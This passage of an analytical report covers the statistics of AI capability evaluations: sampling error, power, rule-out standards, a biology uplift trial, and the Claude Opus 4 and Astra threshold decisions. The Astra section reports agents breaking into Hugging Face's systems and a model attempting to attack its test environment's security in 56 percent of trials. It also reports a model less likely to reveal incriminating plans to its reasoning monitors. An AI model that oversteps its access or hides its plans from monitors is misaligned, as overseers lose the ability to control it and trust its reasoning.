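Even when a developer chooses its people, tasks and baseline well, it tests a model on a limited number of tasks, so chance can put the score on the wrong side of the cutoff. The four-fifths rule has the same problem, and the error is easy to calculate because the rule needs only two selection rates.

### Equal groups that fail the four-fifths rule

The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the true value when only chance separates the two. For the impact ratio, statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and taking logarithms makes its distribution more symmetrical. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants and true selection rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is approximately:

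SE(ln ratio) = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

Suppose 50 men and 50 women take an exam, and everyone has a 50 percent chance of passing. Each group contributes 0.5/25, or 0.02, to the variance of the log ratio of their pass rates, so the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2. The true ratio is 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the logarithm of the 0.8 cutoff is −0.223, about 1.1 standard errors lower. The women's pass rate divided by the men's therefore falls below the cutoff by chance about 13 percent of the time. The reverse ratio falls below it equally often, so an employer whose exam favors neither group would fail the rule about one time in four.

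The product n₁p₁ is the expected number of people in the first group who pass. The error therefore depends mainly on how many people pass, so a hard exam gives much noisier ratios than an easy one with the same number of applicants.

| Applicants per group | True pass rate | Standard error | Chance that the women's ratio is below 0.80 | Chance that either group's is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.2 | 13% | 26% |
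| 50 | 10% | 0.6 | 35% | 70% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.1 | 1% | 3% |

Chance can also hide a real difference. If the men's true pass rate is 50 percent and the women's is 35, the true ratio is 0.70, but with 50 applicants in each group the observed ratio will be 0.80 or higher about 29 percent of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Greenberg, 1979) calculated both kinds of error for two and three groups over a range of true passing rates. In many situations both were large, so much discrimination would go undetected and the agencies would wrongly suspect a substantial fraction of fair employers.

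Real hiring often has several stages and far fewer minority applicants than majority ones. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) simulated two-stage hiring with pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants. In the first study, the majority and minority groups had identical abilities, so every finding of adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 24 of them from the minority group, and selection rates of 10 or 30 percent, false alarms occurred between 10 and 35 percent of the time. In a group of 24, one more or one fewer hire changes the selection rate by about 4 percentage points.

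Roth and his co-authors then added a significance test whenever the ratio fell below 0.80, which eliminated many of the false alarms. In a second study, they gave the two groups realistic differences in test scores, and employers that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the four-fifths rule about 75 percent of the time. Adding a significance test reduced the number of alarms here too, though less decisively, and at least some of those it removed were presumably correct.

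Using the significance test as a second hurdle can only remove signals. Cascio and Aguinis describe a different remedy, proposed by Shoben in 1978, which was to drop the ratio and rely on the significance test, which accounts for sample size. Employers and agencies kept both. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty*, a 2025 paper that takes a Bayesian approach, describes the two as still widely used, separately or together, despite their disadvantages.

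### A model a few points from the cutoff

For a test in which the model either solves each task or does not, the standard error of the score is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

If a model's true success rate is near 50 percent, its score on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the cutoff is 50 percent and a score of exactly 50 counts as reaching it, a model with a true rate of 45 percent will reach the cutoff about 18 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 55 percent will fall short about 13 percent of the time.

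More tasks help with both of these models. With 1,000 tasks, the model at 45 percent would almost never reach the cutoff, but a model at 49 percent still would about 27 percent of the time. A model exactly at the cutoff would reach it about half the time at any large sample size (54 percent of the time with 100 tasks and 50.4 percent with 10,000). Additional tasks only narrow the range of true rates for which the outcome is seriously in doubt. To keep the chance of error below 5 percent, a model has to be about 8 points from the cutoff with 100 tasks, and between 2 and 3 points with 1,000. A developer whose models improve by a few points at a time will probably have one land in that range.

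Adding a significance test, as in hiring, would make this problem worse. If the developer treated a model as over the threshold only when its score was significantly above 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent level, the model would have to solve at least 59 of the 100 tasks. The developer would then miss the model with a true rate of 55 percent about 76 percent of the time, instead of 13 percent. In hiring, the test spares employers needless investigations, but a developer that used it would accept many more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

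### Related tasks

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so that success on one says nothing about success on the next beyond the model's overall rate. A test with five questions on each of 20 laboratory protocols breaks this assumption, because a model that misunderstands a protocol will probably get several of its questions wrong. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

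design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With five tasks per group and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error rises from 5 points to 7.4. The model at 45 percent now reaches the cutoff about 27 percent of the time, and the model at 55 percent falls short about 23 percent of the time.

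Sampling error on real tests can be larger than this because some questions are related. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for this grouping. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the adjusted error was about three times as large, so the test gave only as much information as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The adjustment nearly doubled the error on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but raised it by only 10 percent on another reading test.

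*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many different tests from the same pool of template-generated school mathematics problems. Scores typically varied by 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from its own template, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, conventional 95 percent intervals contained the right value only about half the time. The design effect alone predicted a somewhat smaller increase in variation because it ignored how small the pool of templates was. Predictions that allowed for this were almost exact.

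On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project were only weakly correlated. A test of 40 tasks from just two projects was still about as informative as one of 26 randomly chosen tasks.

The error of a test with very few groups also can't be reliably estimated from the test alone. When Qiu took all 40 programming tasks from one project, intervals based on resampling projects never contained the right score, because there was only one project to resample. Intervals widened with data from ten other AI systems on the same benchmark contained it about 95 percent of the time. This matters for tests like one Anthropic used on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, which consists of two long virology tasks. Running each task a hundred times would measure the model's performance on those two very precisely but give little information about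 how it would do on a third.

### Repeated runs

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models through SWE-bench Verified in 12 configurations, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One configuration scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent on the same 500 tasks. If the cutoff were 25 percent, a developer that ran the test once could have scored above or below it.

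Repeating each task reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having chosen only some tasks. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a 100-task test, four runs per task lower the standard error from 5 percentage points to 3.5, and further runs cannot lower it below 2.9.

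Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied even when the model's temperature was set to zero, partly because of how the hardware processes requests. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero also lowered some scores sharply. One model solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero, so testing it at zero to get a steadier score would have underestimated it by 11 percentage points.

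Averaging over runs may also be the wrong measure, since someone trying to misuse a model can try again. On average, one of the configurations solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on a single attempt and 52.9 percent within five, but only 15.5 percent on all five. The relevant figure depends on the threat. Someone who can easily recognize a correct answer needs only one in several attempts, while someone who can't check the model's advice needs it to be right consistently.

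The variation may persist as models improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency, one component of reliability, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a model solves a given task. The score is 1 if the model always or never solves the task and 0 if it solves it half the time. Across 15 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

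### Imperfect graders

Developers often use another AI model to grade long answers, because experts are slow and expensive. Suppose such a grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 15 percent of wrong ones. A model that truly solves 45 percent of the tasks would have an expected score of 0.45 × 95 + 0.55 × 15, or 51 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent and 100 tasks, it would reach the cutoff about 62 percent of the time. More tasks would not help, as with poor elicitation. With 10,000 tasks, the model would reach the cutoff about 98 percent of the time. A grader that is too strict would produce misses in the same way.

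For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls running statistical tests on a model's raw grades the most dangerous of the common statistical choices in AI evaluation. A developer can have experts regrade a sample of answers, estimate how often the grader errs in each direction, and use those error rates to correct the score. In the example, (51 − 15)/(95 − 15) recovers the true 45 percent. But the two error rates are estimates, and if the experts regrade only a few dozen answers, the corrected score may be off by several points.

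### Very small tests

The usual 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. This approximation can be poor on a small test, and it is worst for scores near 0 and 100 percent. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0 percent, even though a model that sometimes succeeds could also fail all 20.

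*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual confidence interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 tasks, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Miller's adjustment for related tasks relies on the same theorem and also failed on small samples.

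They recommend two alternatives for independent tasks. The Wilson interval includes every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed score, and calculates a separate standard error for each rate. A simple Bayesian method starts by treating all true rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a model that fails all 20 tasks, both methods put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 16 percent, so a developer could not use this test to show that the model succeeds less than 5 percent of the time.

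Some safety evaluations use only a few dozen questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) mentions a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4. Even if the questions were independent, the standard error for a score near 50 percent would be almost 9 percentage points.

### From 8.5 hours to 55

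METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview show how wide the uncertainty interval around a capability estimate can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length. To get an interval, it repeatedly resamples its task groups, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time.

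In March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The upper end is more than six times the lower. If a policy had a cutoff of 40 hours, a typical working week, the model could have been well below or well above it. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR had little evidence in the range that mattered most, and it gives no precise estimates above 16 hours.

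Adding long tasks can narrow the interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours. But the expansion also changed the estimates. GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which was within its earlier interval, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just outside its earlier interval of 4.0 to 16.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its intervals account for the chance selection of tasks of the same kind, but not for a change in the kind of task. They also leave out any systematic error in the human completion times, which METR had measured for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated for the rest.

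METR (2026) has said that people overstate the precision of these figures, although errors are somewhat smaller when comparing models, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. By Miller's formula, comparing two models task by task halves the variance of the difference if their results on individual tasks are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5. This helps a developer judge whether a new model is better than its predecessor, but not whether it has reached a fixed cutoff.

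### Error bars in system cards

Developers do not consistently publish this kind of uncertainty. Reed and colleagues compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed then available. All three gave results for a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals. Google's report left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six chemistry and biology results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three, and the differences on the other three were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

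Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. In the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report each score's uncertainty and the number of runs behind it. Proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST also call for confidence intervals.

Confidence intervals are harder to give for expert judgments, which developers increasingly rely on as models pass the quick tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much the model helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. A 95 percent interval for the average of those three ratings, calculated with the usual formula,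 would cover almost the entire scale. Anthropic plotted each expert's rating separately, which at least lets readers see the disagreement.

In another exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish how large the remaining gap is. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs of teams that could take the top two places.

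## Power and the burden of proof

A test too small to measure an effect precisely will often miss it altogether. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Power matters most when a developer reports "no significant difference" between people who used its model and people who did not, because a test with low power usually gives that result whether or not the model is dangerous.

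### A trial with 20 people per arm

Suppose 15 percent of novices can complete a laboratory procedure on their own and 30 percent can complete it with a model's help. A trial would compare two groups, or arms, one with the model and one without. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level, each arm needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

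Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225, or about 118 people per arm.

With 20 people per arm, the power is only about 21 percent, so almost four trials in five would show no significant difference even though the model doubles a novice's chance of success. Fisher's exact test, a more conservative test that researchers often use for small samples, would detect the difference only about 12 percent of the time. In about one trial in six, the people with the model would do no better than the people without it.

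A null result from such a trial should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. If a tester initially sees a 20 percent chance that the model has this effect and an 80 percent chance that it has none, a null result with 20 people per arm lowers the estimated chance of an effect only to about 17 percent. A null result with 118 people per arm would lower it to about 5 percent.

The required sample size grows quickly as success becomes rarer. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent takes about 430 people per arm, and detecting one from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300. This is a problem for tests of weapons ability, because novices almost always fail the tasks that best represent the threat.

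Actual trials have often been far smaller. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Grades carry more information than a pass or fail, but with ten people per group, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average assisted plan would score higher than roughly 90 percent of the unassisted ones.

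Employers have the same trouble with small samples. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared the false-alarm rates and power of several significance tests for adverse impact. All of them had low power in small samples, so significance testing was of limited value whichever test an employer chose. In the earlier example of 50 men and 50 women with true pass rates of 50 and 35 percent, the four-fifths rule misses the difference about 29 percent of the time, and a standard significance test misses it about two-thirds of the time. Because the plaintiff in a discrimination case has to show the disparity first, having few applicants gives an employer some protection.

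### No successes in 29 attempts

Some tests have no comparison group. Testers give a model, or people using it, a dangerous task and count the successes. Even if no attempt succeeds, the model may still be able to do the task.

A model with a true success rate of p will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the rate is 10 percent, the chance of 29 straight failures is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 percent. So 29 straight failures are just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 10 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent, testers need 299 straight failures. In general, n straight failures put the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n.

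The attempts also have to be independent, so 299 tries by one person would not be enough.

A fairly harmless model with a true success rate of 1 percent still has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts, and a single success would prevent the testers from showing that its rate is below 10 percent. To clear such a model reliably, a developer needs more than the minimum 29 attempts.

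### The wet-lab trial

When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its biology results were ambiguous, it mentioned "supporting an extensive wet-lab trial" without naming it. It almost certainly meant the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They thank four Anthropic employees and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers for help with the study. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

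The research group Active Site ran the largest public randomized trial of its kind. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

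Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

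That interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial therefore could not exclude a doubling, which might well count as significant help under a policy.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, a difference they would have had 90 percent power to detect with about 75 people per arm. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. But the DNA and virus tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and only nine of 153 people finished all three tasks. As with the four-fifths rule, precision depended more on the number of successes than on the number of people. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent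 to detect a tripling. By the formula above, they would have needed about 320 people per arm, four times as many as they had, to detect a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate with 80 percent power.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raises success on a typical task to 1.42 times the rate without AI, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit of mid-2025 models was probably modest and that effects above 2.6 times were unlikely. But that limit applies to one typical task, and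 gains can compound over a sequence of tasks.

The trial also probably understates the relevant effect, by an unknown amount, because a more determined user might do better than its participants did. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

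A larger trial would also take longer, and these studies can already take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during Active Site's eight weeks of laboratory work, and six more months passed before the results appeared. Anthropic gave this as one reason why such trials had not settled the matter for its own models.

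### Safe until shown dangerous, or the reverse

When a test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, the developer's starting assumption decides the outcome. If the developer assumes a model is safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, a weak test makes release more likely. A rule-out standard instead treats the model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below, so the same test makes safeguards more likely.

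Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 15-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate, from 15 to 30 percent. A developer that assumes safety adds safeguards only if the group with the model does significantly better than the group without it. A developer with a rule-out standard omits safeguards only if the whole 95 percent interval for the rise lies below 15 points. The table gives the approximate error rates for a model exactly at the threshold and a model that has no effect.

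| People per arm | Starting assumption | Model at the threshold goes without safeguards (miss) | Model with no effect gets safeguards (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Safe | 79% | 2.5% |
| 20 | Over the threshold | 2.5% | 74% |
| 118 | Safe | 20% | 2.5% |
| 118 | Over the threshold | 2.5% | 10% |

With 20 people per arm, each developer usually keeps its default conclusion, whatever the model can do. With 118 per arm, the conclusion depends much more on the model's capabilities. Which error a developer should be more willing to accept depends on the consequences of each.

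The starting assumption also affects which tests a developer will want to pay for. If a model is assumed safe, a company that wants to release it has an incentive to run a small trial, which is cheaper and less likely to detect a danger. Under a rule-out standard, the same company needs a large trial, because only precise evidence can exempt it from the safeguards. Developers usually choose the size of their own tests, so this incentive may matter as much as the error rates.

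Whether Active Site's trial would have led a developer to add safeguards depends on both the burden of proof and the threshold. A developer that assumed safety would have added none, because the trial found no significant difference. A developer that had to rule out a doubling of the success rate would have needed safeguards, because the interval reached 2.62. If the threshold were a tripling, the trial would have ruled it out, and the developer would not have needed them.

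### Claude Opus 4

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on May 14, 2025 included a rule-out standard. To keep a model under baseline safeguards, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It had to identify the most serious ways someone could misuse the model, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not elicit them. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold."

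Anthropic required no further testing of a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment. It defined "notably more capable" as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in elicitation.

Anthropic applied the standard within weeks. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the lower weapons threshold to stay at the baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). But the model had done somewhat better than earlier ones on proxy tests for biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next leading model before knowing whether they were necessary.

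That model was Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, which these results did not establish. It released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

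The main change for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations live and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One requires two people to authorize access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights.

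Anthropic described the decision as precautionary and wrote that its policy allowed it to choose a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the company had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so under the policy it had to act as if the model was over.

Anthropic also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. Nine months later it still could not say whether its models were over the threshold, and the safeguards were still in place. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic had warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk.

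### Astra

OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized it in 2025 for not specifying how sure the company must be before deciding that a model is below a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI nevertheless began treating a model as potentially over a threshold before confirming that it was.

The threshold was Critical for cybersecurity, the level at which the framework calls for a halt in development. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

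On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions on its own.

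During an earlier hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its systems. OpenAI's response to the incident overlapped with its response to Astra, so it is hard to tell what the threshold alone would have led the company to do.

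By August 18, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary, but its measures had become more specific. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many other Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more isolated systems. When a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. This procedure is a rule-out standard on a small scale. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

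On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

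A test with low statistical power can still show that a model is able to break into a browser, because one verified success is enough. Even a hundred failures wouldn't prove that it is unable to. It is less certain how far a success generalizes. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the targets OpenAI described were a browser, a browser engine and an operating system, so the company still had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere.

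Testers can let a model attack real software in an isolated system and see whether the attack works, but they can't let novices make a real pathogen. This difference helps explain why OpenAI resolved its uncertainty in 25 days while Anthropic's lasted at least nine months. Without such a test in biology, a developer may be unable to confirm or rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and its starting assumption may determine how it treats the model for years.

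The designation did not lead to another halt. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28, after adding new security requirements, and it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient when it announced that the model was Critical. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to manipulate the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

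Claiming that safeguards are sufficient also means claiming that something will not happen, so low statistical power is again a problem. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even 299 independent tests without an attempt would show only that the rate was below 1 percent under those conditions, and Astra performs far more tasks than that. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the monitors read.

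### When the standard flags every capable model

One objection to a rule-out standard is that it will flag every capable model, which would make its warnings nearly uninformative. In the table above, the standard with 20 people per arm flags 97.5 percent of models at the threshold but also 74 percent of models with no effect. If a tester initially gives a model a 20 percent chance of being at the threshold and an 80 percent chance of having no effect, a flag raises the first figure to only about 25 percent. With 118 people per arm, a flag would raise it to about 70 percent.

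Biology may already be close to this position. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies and found that the most common ones were public benchmarks that models had quickly saturated. Anthropic has also had difficulty using its own flagged models to persuade governments, which fits the objection.

The reply is that the standard exists to decide what a developer does while it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous, and a flag can be useful for that even if it conveys little information. Classifiers block help with biological weapons whether or not the developer has proved that the model could provide it. Anthropic's classifiers needed only moderate extra computing, and the company later judged that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It also said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise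 would have.

The standard did not flag every model. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and found that Sonnet 4's more modest improvements did not approach the level of concern. In 2025, at least, the tests could still distinguish a company's strongest model from its second strongest.

The reply is convincing where safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. It is weaker at higher thresholds, where Anthropic has warned that one company might be unable to provide the necessary protections alone. A developer that can neither show its model is below the threshold nor provide the safeguards will be tempted to accept weaker evidence or rewrite the policy. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026, when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its research-automation threshold, and it replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

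Developers can lose less information by reporting "we cannot rule out that the model is over the threshold" separately from "we have shown that it is over," even if both lead to the same safeguards. OpenAI did this with Astra. On August 7 it announced that it was uncertain and was taking precautions, and on September 1 it announced that it had seen the model break into well-protected software.

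## Many tests, many models, repeated looks

A developer's safety policy may have several thresholds with several tests for each, and the developer runs those tests on each new model, often more than once. Each additional result raises the probability that at least one is wrong by chance. Employers face the same problem when they apply the four-fifths rule to more than two groups.

### Ten equal groups

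Even when every group has the same true selection rate, the observed rates differ by chance, and the gap between the lowest and highest tends to widen with more groups. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Greenberg calculated how many applicants each group needs for the expected lowest pass rate to be at least four-fifths of the expected highest, for up to ten equal groups. With a true pass rate of 50 percent, a normal approximation gives about 26 applicants per group for two groups, 58 for three and 192 for ten.

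Even 192 applicants per group would not protect an employer very well, because that only brings the typical result up to the cutoff. The table shows how often a fair exam with a 50 percent pass rate would fail the rule.

| Number of equal groups | 50 applicants per group | 200 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 5 | 80% | 17% |
| 10 | 98% | 43% |

The more tests a safety policy has, the more likely it is to flag a harmless model. Suppose a policy has four thresholds and five tests for each, and every test has a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model. If the tests are independent, 64 percent of harmless models will set off at least one of them. A developer that tests eight models a year, all of them harmless, will have 160 results and should expect about eight false alarms.

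Eight models a year is realistic, since Anthropic assessed at least that many in 2026. It announced the last of them in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), only ten weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1. The number of tests can be far higher than 20. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks for its review of Mythos 5.1. If each benchmark had a cutoff with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a harmless model would reach about 11 of the cutoffs.

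### Any one test or all ten

Whether a false alarm on one test triggers safeguards depends on how the developer combines the results. If any one test can trigger them, the relevant figure is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. For ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

The developer could avoid nearly all of these false alarms by acting only when all ten tests flag the model. But if each test has 80 percent power, all ten will flag a dangerous model only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

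Requiring three flags out of ten produces about 1 percent false alarms and misses almost no models that are dangerous in every way the tests measure. But if the tests cover ten separate routes to harm and a model is over the threshold on just one, the rule will usually miss it, because the other nine tests will flag it no more often than they would a harmless model.

| Safeguards apply if | Harmless model flagged | Model over the line on all ten flagged | Model over the line on one flagged |
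|---|---|---|---|
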